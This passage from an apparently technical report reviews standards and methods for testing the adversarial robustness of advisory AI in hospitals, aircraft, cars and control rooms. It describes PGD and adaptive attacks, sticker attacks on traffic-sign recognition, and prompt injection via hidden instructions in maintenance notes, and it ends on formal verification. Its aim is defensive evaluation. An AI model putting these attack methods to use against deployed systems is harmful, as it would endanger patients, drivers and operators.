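The CEN-CENELEC draft turns paragraph 5 into a procedure. The provider of a scan tool would first describe the circumstances of use, such as who can alter an image between the scanner and the model. It would next identify the model's vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. Then it would choose measures, test them and document each step. A separate part of the documentation would cover the instructions for use.

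The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This fits a scan with a few altered pixels, but it fits a phantom aircraft less well because the attacker makes up the whole signal. The draft also defines model evasion, in which an attacker alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. The clause on countermeasures covers both, so a provider who tested only small changes would be relying on the narrower definition.

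Prompt injection has its own definitions, but they overlap with data poisoning. CEN-CENELEC's account of data poisoning includes poisoning data that a model retrieves during use. If someone puts a maintenance note with hidden instructions in a plant's database, the attack could count as data poisoning, indirect prompt injection or both. The countermeasures for each are in different clauses, so the provider should check both.

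For most kinds of attack, the draft sorts measures under the five verbs in the Act. In the control room they might look like this:

- Prevent: only staff who have signed in can add maintenance notes.
- Detect: software flags notes that seem to address the model.
- Respond: the model stops advising, and the operator sees a message explaining why.
- Resolve: engineers remove the note and close the gap that let it in.
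- Control: the screen always shows the raw pressure reading next to the advice.

The last of these, control, is the most relevant to advisory components. The draft defines a control as a technical or organisational measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. An operator's check of each suggestion against an independent instrument could presumably count as one. However, that check wouldn't prevent or detect an attack on the model's inputs, so the provider would still need to justify leaving out the other kinds of measure. The draft also doesn't replace the separate requirements on human oversight.

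#### Testing and acceptance

The clause on adversarial testing covers choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover when in the life cycle to test, and red-team tests, in which people act as attackers and may combine several methods.

Assumptions about what an attacker knows can determine the result of a robustness test. Suppose one team attacks a scan tool without access to its parameters and succeeds in 4 percent of cases, while another team with full access succeeds in 85 percent. Both figures could be accurate, but a provider who reported only the first would make the tool look safe. A hospital should ask how much access the testers had, particularly if the tool uses a publicly available model that an attacker can download and study.

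The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long and has to cover high-risk systems as different as exam scoring and water supply. A single robust-accuracy figure probably could not suit them all. The introduction describes the aim as a level of resilience appropriate to the system's purpose, context and foreseeable misuse. The provider will probably have to propose a figure and defend it.

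*Lost in Vagueness* criticises the planned standards for this kind of generality. It notes that the Commission's request calls for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from, and argues that standards written for every sector don't give enough detail. It proposes adding layers specific to the use case, data and model. The paper dates from November 2025, before the May 2026 draft, but the criticism still seems fair. What an attacker can change differs so much between a scan tool and a language model that a shared procedure can't determine which tests to run.

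CEN-CENELEC states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and that following the document does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a defensive technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable, because nobody has a complete defence against adversarial examples or prompt injection. But it also means that a buyer can't infer from compliance how often an attack would succeed, and needs the test results to find out.

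#### Status of the European standards

CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to its members for formal comment (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026, and the German enquiry ran until 15 July. A standards catalogue lists publication for 12 January 2027, but such dates often slip. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, noted in an October 2026 update that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published. The rest, including prEN 18282, were still in development.

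The first edition may closely resemble the draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts right after publication. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weakness that reviewers noticed in summer 2026 could remain in the edition that providers use first.

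The robustness standard is much further behind, and renumbering has made it hard to find. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, refers readers of its non-binding robustness guideline to prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

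DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project list, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of Part 5 and shows no draft. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title above a summary about transparency, so anyone who orders Part 2 for guidance on robustness will get the wrong document. Work on Part 2 began in September 2025, and its draft has an edition date of January 2027, about 16 months later. If Part 5 takes about as long, its draft would appear around December 2027, just as the first high-risk requirements start to apply. It could come sooner, since the committee had already worked on robustness under the old Part 2.

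Until these standards are ready, a provider can still comply with Article 15, but it has no presumption of conformity and has to make the full case for compliance itself.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series measures

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that surveys the methods. Part 2, an international standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which can mathematically prove that a network's output stays within limits for a given range of inputs. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test a network on many samples and estimate how often it fails.

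The December 2025 draft of Part 3 requires the organization to define the conditions in which it will use the model and specify the disturbances the model should withstand. The organization must choose and justify thresholds and test the model against them, including with meaningful combinations of disturbances. It must also check the model regularly once it is in use, more often if the risk is high. If a hospital supplier simplifies the model's arithmetic to run it on cheaper hardware, the draft recommends checking that the model still meets its thresholds.

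On attacks, the draft has much less to offer. The clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. It suggests computing the rate of misclassification when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed maximum. In symbols, for $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, the rate is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\right], \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

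Here $f$ is the model, $\delta_i$ is the change the attack found for input $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The bracket is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, so $1 - R(\varepsilon)$ is the robust accuracy.

The result depends heavily on choices the draft leaves open. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker make larger changes. A weak attack may fail to find a harmful change that exists, which makes $R$ look better than it is. The second sentence names some methods for creating the changes, including the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many and usually finds more errors. A tester may use either. The clause doesn't mention adaptive attacks or what the attacker knows, and its wording is permissive ("can", not "shall").

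The user also sets the threshold. In one of the draft's methods, the tester measures accuracy under normal and disturbed conditions, and the model passes if the difference is below a limit fixed in advance:

$$A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{disturbed}} < \tau$$

Suppose a scan tool is right on 94 percent of ordinary images, 91 percent of images with random noise and 35 percent of images that an attacker has altered. With $\tau$ set at 5 percentage points, the tool passes for noise, where accuracy drops by 3 points, and fails for attacks, where it drops by 59. Under ISO/IEC, the maker should call the tool robust only "along that property", here random noise, but a sales brochure could easily omit the qualifier.

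The draft also lets a maker who sets no threshold at the start of a project set one during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. This is another loophole, because the maker can find out what the model can do and then pick a limit it will meet, although waiting is sensible if nobody knows yet what is achievable. The draft requires a written justification, so an assessor can at least ask why the limit is 60 points instead of 5.

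Another method in Part 3 estimates the probability that a model breaks a robustness requirement. It works well for random disturbances but can mislead when there is an attacker. If one in a million random changes to an image hides a tumour from the model, the model may pass, even though an attacker needs to find only one such change.

Part 3 has no separate rule for advisory use, but it allows an organization to achieve robustness partly through people. Its example is a system that detects unusual input and hands control to an operator. The test can then measure how reliably the system detects such input. A scan tool could similarly decline to mark an image and ask the radiologist to read it unaided. However, an attacker may design an image that fools both the model and the detector, so testers need to attack both at once.

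### Baseline security documents

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a published European standard, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. The standard's 13 principles run from design to disposal. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and developers must test for security before release. The standard recommends independent testers but doesn't prescribe particular attacks or a pass mark.

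Under one of the 13 principles, on human responsibility, developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, for example by making them explainable. Explanations are useful for an advisory component if they rely on evidence that the attacker can't alter. An explanation generated from a poisoned maintenance note may only make bad advice more convincing.

ETSI's 2024 technical report TR 104 066 describes methods for testing the security of AI. It discusses the oracle problem, which is that testers often don't know in advance what the right output for a test input is. They can usually reuse the original diagnosis for a slightly altered X-ray. But when a control-room language model receives fifty alarms and a forged note, experts may disagree about what it should have suggested, so it is harder to tell whether the attack succeeded.

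The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It suggests priorities for each of the framework's outcomes. An organization could use these to decide whether the plant should first control access to the maintenance notes or monitor the model's output. The draft is less useful to an assessor deciding whether a particular model is robust enough, because it gives no test protocol.

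ISO/IEC TR 5469, the functional safety report that defines usage levels A1 to D, has a clause on adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs. The clause describes these attacks and general ways to reduce the risk from them. It does not treat an adviser at Level A2 more leniently than a model that acts automatically at Level A1. Its main value is that it alerts safety engineers to such attacks.

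### Aviation security and robustness objectives

Aviation already has a binding security rule that applies whether or not a system uses AI. Under EASA's certification specification CS 25.1319, the maker of a large aeroplane must protect its equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm safety. The maker must show that it has identified and assessed the security risks, and mitigated them where necessary. The rule applies equally to equipment that controls the aircraft and equipment that advises the pilots.

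The accompanying guidance includes forged data in the definition but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. A forged transponder reply that creates a phantom aircraft would count, but a transmitter that drowned out the real replies would not. A maker who tests only for forged signals has therefore covered the security rule but not jamming, which can also deprive the crew of good advice.

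EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning adds objectives specific to AI. Applicants should identify information-security risks that affect safety, including threats that arise from machine learning. They should also document how they will reduce these risks and verify that their defences work. Separate objectives call for testing whether the model is robust in adverse conditions and whether it is stable, meaning that small changes in input don't cause disproportionate changes in output. These objectives apply whether or not anyone is attacking the model.

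The separation can lead two teams to miss the same attack. A machine-learning team might test a collision adviser with random radio noise and report that it is stable. A security team might check the aircraft's networks and find no way in. Neither would have tested a carefully timed false reply that arrives through the antenna, which is a legitimate input. An applicant can close this gap by having the security team specify the signals an attacker could send and the machine-learning team test the model on them.

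The guidance covers both Level 1 and Level 2 AI, so its objectives still apply to advisory uses. EASA's proposed specifications for AI would give some of this guidance more legal weight.

### Medical device security in the United States

Section 524B of US device law applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of the software components. These rules cover a networked scan-analysis tool even though a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

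The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model, a security risk assessment, and reports on tests with malformed or unexpected inputs and on penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. It doesn't specify how many attacks a device must resist. It also recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness, instead of estimating the probability of an attack from past data. This is the better approach for adversarial examples, because a hospital that has never noticed an attack may still have been attacked.

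Most of that guidance concerns ordinary software security. A manufacturer could follow much of it, by encrypting connections and issuing updates promptly, and still sell an image model that misses a tumour after a small change to the scan. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addressed this more directly, listing model evasion and data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider, but it didn't set a minimum robust accuracy either.

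## Testing image and sensor models by attacking them

The standards leave the choice of attack mostly to the maker, so a score such as "94 percent robust" could come from a demanding test or an easy one. A buyer needs to know exactly what the maker claims and how hard the tester tried to disprove it to judge the score.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a robustness claim has to state the component under test, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. A claim about a hospital's scan tool might be: "If someone who knows the model and can edit the image files changes each pixel's brightness by at most 1 percent, the tool still marks at least 90 percent of tumours." This claim includes a threat model, without which the maker could dismiss any failed test as unrealistic.

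### Projected gradient descent

Most tests of image models treat the attack as an optimisation problem. A model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets further from the right one. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

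Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original image, $y$ the right answer and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The expression $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ means the largest change to any pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. Researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 3 percent of the range.

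For a large neural network, nobody can find the best $\delta$ exactly in a reasonable time, so testers search for a good one. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented as the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. A gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attack works as follows:

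1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often dozens or hundreds of times, then check whether the model gives a wrong answer.

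In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a scan had only two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the tool marked it as suspicious if $3x_1-2x_2$ was above 0.5. A scan with a tumour has pixels of 0.60 and 0.50, so its score is 0.80 and the tool marks it. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.10 in total, in steps of 0.04, and in this example starts from the original scan. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second lowers the score to 0.60 after one step and 0.40 after two, so the tool no longer marks the scan. A third step would take the pixels to 0.48 and 0.62, beyond the 0.10 limit, so the projection moves them back to 0.50 and 0.60, where the score is 0.30.

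In this toy example the best direction never changes, so one large step would have worked just as well. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD recalculates it after each small step.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The final losses were similar, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. That held for the models they studied, but later researchers built models on which PGD fails badly even though adversarial examples exist.

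### Attackers with full knowledge, queries or a sticker

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack. NIST's catalogue, AI 100-2, calls it an evasion attack because it manipulates the input while the model is in use.

If the model returns a confidence score, a black-box attacker can make small changes to the input and keep those that lower the score. NIST calls this a score-based attack. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final answer, such as "marked" or "not marked", and usually needs many more queries. A scan tool that displays "87 percent suspicious" therefore helps an attacker more than one that only draws a box, though radiologists may find the percentage useful.

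An attacker who can't query the model at all can still try a transfer attack, using adversarial examples designed on a similar model.

In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object or signal in front of the sensor instead of editing the sensor's data. The change has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary. Attackers can design it with or without full knowledge of the model. The false transponder replies that trigger collision alerts are a physical attack on a radio sensor. The rules of TCAS II are public, so attackers can work out which replies they need without using gradients.

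### Why weak attacks make a model look safe

As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. Certification provides a lower bound. Measuring by attack gives makers a bad incentive, since their models score better when they put less effort into the attack.

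Testers often inflate robustness scores by mistake. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by multiplying all of a model's output scores by 1,000. This doesn't change the model's decisions, so the model is no more robust, but PGD may stop working.

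Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is score-based and tries random changes without using gradients. The model counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

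This way of counting makes a large difference. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 80. Each attack alone reduces robust accuracy to 60 percent, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 20 percent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended scoring each image by the best attack against it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of attacks, on 49 models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model had 89.48 percent accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0 percent under the full set.

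#### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack runs the same way against every model, so a defence can withstand it without being robust. Adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence, can expose the weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on all thirteen defences it selected from leading conferences, although the developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own and often targeted the one component on which the defence depended.

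One of the thirteen defenses replaced a standard part of the network with one that makes the output jump after tiny changes to the input, so that the gradients are useless to an attacker. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50 percent, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40 percent by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. In the AutoAttack results, Square Attack had beaten the gradient-based attacks by more than 10 points despite using less information, which was a sign that something was wrong. The software now prints a warning when this happens.

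Language models can break some image defences on their own, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark of this ability. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the best agent on this benchmark broke 75 percent of the defences in simplified exercises and 13 percent of those in real research code, while a stronger language model broke 54 and 21 percent. These results are from 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. A manufacturer shouldn't count on attackers lacking the expertise to study its defence.

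Automation helps testers too. Talluri's tool offers more than 50 attacks and starts with a quick check for misleading gradients. The gradients were misleading in 92 percent of the cases it flagged, so it raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't show how many models with misleading gradients it missed. The tool also estimates robustness about 30 times faster than PGD, but researchers have validated the method behind the estimate only on convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Testers could use both checks to decide where to look first, but a clean result from them is weak evidence for approving a product.

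### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench ranks image models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found with an adaptive attack. Testers have full knowledge of the model. The models sort photographs into ten categories in CIFAR-10, a hundred in CIFAR-100 and a thousand in ImageNet.

RobustBench excludes models that answer partly at random, that have zero gradients, or that run an optimisation each time they classify an image. Such features can defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If a scan tool adds random noise to its inputs as a defence, the standard test is not enough, so its maker needs an adaptive one.

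*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models in the ranking with ordinary models, which were not designed to resist attacks. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset.

| Dataset and limit $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
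| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

When Bunzel made this comparison in July 2026, the newest model in the ranking was from 2024.

Even the leading defended CIFAR-10 model loses 18 points of accuracy under attack. Without an attack, it is about 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, partly because the two models have different designs. For ImageNet, Bunzel compared every defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a very similar design, and the defended models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average.

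A hospital would accept this lower accuracy across all its ordinary scans and benefit only during an attack. The exact figures won't carry over from photographs to X-rays, but the trade-off probably will. It is easier to accept in an advisory component, where a radiologist may catch some of the extra errors, than in a fully autonomous system, where each error takes effect.

RobustBench can help a developer choose a training method, but Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, since the benchmark's attacks may not represent all realistic threats.

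### Scoring missed and false warnings separately

Robust accuracy gives every error the same weight, although in a warning system a missed tumour can kill someone and a false mark usually takes up a minute of a radiologist's time. Even in RobustBench, where no category matters more than another, Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between categories and was especially low for "deer".

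Let $M$ be the share of dangerous cases in which the component gives no warning under attack, $F$ the share of safe cases in which it gives a false one, and $\pi$ the share of test cases that are dangerous. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1-\pi M-(1-\pi)F$$

If danger is rare, $\pi$ is small and $M$ hardly affects the result. For example, two hypothetical scan tools are tested on 50 scans with tumours and 950 without.

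| Result under attack | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed, out of 50 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) |
| Healthy scans marked, out of 950 | 19 (2%) | 114 (12%) |
| Robust accuracy | 94.1% | 88.1% |

Tool A has the higher robust accuracy, but an attacker can hide four out of five tumours from it, so a hospital that bought on robust accuracy alone would choose the wrong tool. However, 114 of Tool B's 159 marks are false, and radiologists who see that many false marks may stop paying attention, as pilots did with phantom collision alerts. If someone alters a single patient's scan, $M$ is roughly the chance that the tool misses that patient's tumour.

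To measure both rates, a tester needs attacks that lower the scores of dangerous inputs and attacks that raise the scores of safe ones. Before testing, the tester should also fix the warning threshold at the value the hospital will use. Otherwise the maker could report $M$ at a low threshold, where the tool marks nearly everything, and $F$ at a high one.

AutoAttack must be adapted for a model whose only possible answers are "warn" and "don't warn", because one of its loss functions uses the model's third- and fourth-highest scores, and such a model has only two. The tester can use the plain difference between the two scores instead, but should then describe the test as a modified AutoAttack.

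### Stickers on traffic signs

Many cars recognize traffic signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. The system is advisory as long as the driver controls the speed. Researchers had fooled image models of this kind with printed stickers, but they had rarely tried this on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four cars from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference.

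The researchers tried to use stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed-limit signs, including one that recognizes both. For each sign, the researchers reproduced three published attack methods and designed the stickers using two publicly available image models, because they had no access to the cars' software. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver would need it.

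Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred between research models.

Those earlier reported transfer rates were a poor guide to which stickers would fool the cars. One of the two successful stickers came from a method with a rate below 20 percent, and the method with the highest rate, 89.8 percent, didn't fool any of the cars.

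#### A memory for signs

Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, which may explain some of the failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Those three cars still acted as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera might detect the sign. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If $q$ is the chance of success at one moment and there are $m$ such moments, then

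$$P_{\text{hide}}=q^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q=0.5$ and $m=5$, the attacker hides a real sign 3 percent of the time and creates a false one 97 percent of the time. A test that averaged results over individual video frames would report 50 percent for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to attacks that used full knowledge of the research models they targeted. One attack hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames but, by the formula, on only 6.6 percent of approaches to the sign. Another hid the sign on 45.1 percent of approaches and created a false sign on 87.6 percent.

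The formula treats each moment as independent, but a sticker that works at one moment will probably work at the next, since the sign and the light are the same. Hiding a sign is therefore easier, and creating a false one harder, than the formula predicts, though creating a false sign should still be easier than hiding a real one.

Memory alone can't explain the field results. The stickers fooled only one car, which has the memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues describe memory as only a potential factor.

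The attacks' low success rate may also overstate how robust the cars are. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds, so the camera has far fewer chances to detect the sign. Each combination also had only three runs, and an attack that works 40 percent of the time would fail all three about one time in five. Wang and colleagues reply that each run contains many separate chances for detection and that the three runs never disagreed, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

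They didn't test false signs on the cars, even though their analysis suggests that this is the greater weakness. The consequences of a false sign depend on how the car responds to it. If a false stop sign appears only on the dashboard, the driver can look up and see that there is no sign, but if the software applies the brakes, the car may stop in moving traffic.

The memory is outside the image model, so testing only the model would have missed it. Testers of advisory components should therefore record what reaches the user as well as what the model outputs.

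### Are small pixel changes realistic?

Many engineers find PGD tests artificial. A vandal can't change every pixel of a car's camera image by 3 percent, and a criminal who could edit a hospital's scans might replace them with someone else's. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have criticised robustness to small changes as a measure, and describe such robustness as necessary but not sufficient.

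Researchers usually limit the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its range because a change that small shouldn't alter what the image shows, and because a common limit lets them compare models. Neither reason concerns a particular attacker, so a safety test should instead base the limit on what the attacker can reach.

An attacker who has broken into the hospital's image archive can change any pixel by any amount, limited only by what the radiologist would notice. If nobody looks at the scans that the tool leaves unmarked, there is no limit. An attacker with a printer can completely change the appearance of the sign's surface but nothing else in the scene, so the test should limit the sticker's size and position instead of its brightness. An attacker with a radio transmitter near an airport is limited by timing, signal strength and what the collision logic accepts as a plausible aircraft. If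 a control-room language model reads maintenance notes, an attacker can put instructions in the notes, so the tester should try prompt injection.

PGD still works with many of these limits. The tester only has to replace the projection step, for example with one that undoes any change outside the sticker. The standard test with small pixel changes is still a quick first check, and failing it is a serious result for a tool whose image files an attacker could edit. It reveals little about whether a tool that passes can withstand stickers.

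An attacker can choose any available change, so the tester should report the worst result instead of the average. Talluri found that for leading CIFAR-10 models, the average result across several types of change was 23.5 points higher than the worst.

In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train maker Alstom suggest another way to judge realism. They would check whether the change needed to fool a model is so large that a person would notice it, or that the error is excusable, as when a black sheet covers a signal. But a visible change protects people only if someone is looking at the same input and realises that the change matters. A driver may mistake an adversarial sticker for graffiti, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether radiologists notice altered images.

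### What an auditor needs to see

A maker usually runs these tests itself, so somebody else has to decide whether the results support the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 percent of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tested how well the requirements work in real audits.

The auditor's access limits what an audit can establish. With black-box access, an auditor can't run PGD on the scan tool, and so may miss weaknesses that an attacker with a stolen copy would find. White-box access removes this problem. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documents and internal test results. It could be the most revealing of the three, because it may show, for example, that the maker ran ten attacks and reported only the four that failed.

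After the survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement for components the maker doesn't control. A supplier might update the image model inside a scan tool without changing anything the radiologist can see. The old attack results would then describe a model the hospital no longer uses, so the tester would have to attack the new one, including with adaptive attacks if its defences have changed.

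## Proving that small input changes cannot alter the advice

A model that withstands every attack in testing may still be vulnerable to one the testers missed. A mathematical proof can rule this out by showing that no input change within a stated bound alters the output. This guarantee, called certified robustness, doesn't cover changes outside the bound. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 describes methods for such proofs.

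The toy scan tool that marks a two-pixel scan if $3x_1-2x_2$ is above 0.5 shows the idea. A scan with pixels of 0.60 and 0.50 scores 0.80. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest score they can reach is

$$3(0.60-\varepsilon)-2(0.50+\varepsilon)=0.80-5\varepsilon$$

This stays above 0.5 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.06, so one line of algebra covers infinitely many altered scans.

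A neural network is harder to analyse because many of its nodes are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged (it is "active") and turns a negative number into 0 (it is "inactive"). If someone knew the state of every ReLU, the network would reduce to simple algebra like the above. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

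### ACAS Xu, a collision adviser made of 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. It belongs to a family of systems meant to succeed TCAS II, which advises climbs and descents. Its developers stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for an aircraft computer, so researchers tried replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that an early prototype of these networks gives sensible advice.

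The system has seven inputs:

- the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction $\theta$ of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading $\psi$, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed $v_{\text{own}}$
- the intruder's speed $v_{\text{int}}$
- the time $\tau$ until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
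- the previous advisory

The prototype can issue five advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through 300 ReLUs in six layers, and gives every advisory a score. The prototype then issues the advisory with the lowest score.

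A proof about the networks is equally valid whether a remote pilot decides on the turn or the autopilot makes it at once.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, with $s_a$ for the score of advisory $a$ and COC for "clear of conflict", the property is

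$$s_{\text{COC}} > \min_{a\neq \text{COC}} s_a$$

for every input that satisfies

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960$$

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A heading $\psi$ close to $\pi$ means the intruder is flying in the opposite direction.

Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks on which they tested it, but the guarantee is modest. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so at the same height they would meet in under a second, too late for a turn to help much. The proof rules out one absurd piece of advice but doesn't show that good advice comes in time. Katz and colleagues left to later work the proof that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision.

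### How Reluplex checks a property

Reluplex is a program that looks for a counterexample, here an input in the stated region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. For each ReLU it keeps two values, one for what goes in and one for what comes out, and it lets them disagree for a while. The search goes roughly like this:

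1. Give every value in the network a provisional setting.
2. If a value is outside its permitted range, adjust it along with the values that depend on it.
3. If a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, correct one of the two. This may push another value out of range, in which case go back to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and solve each.
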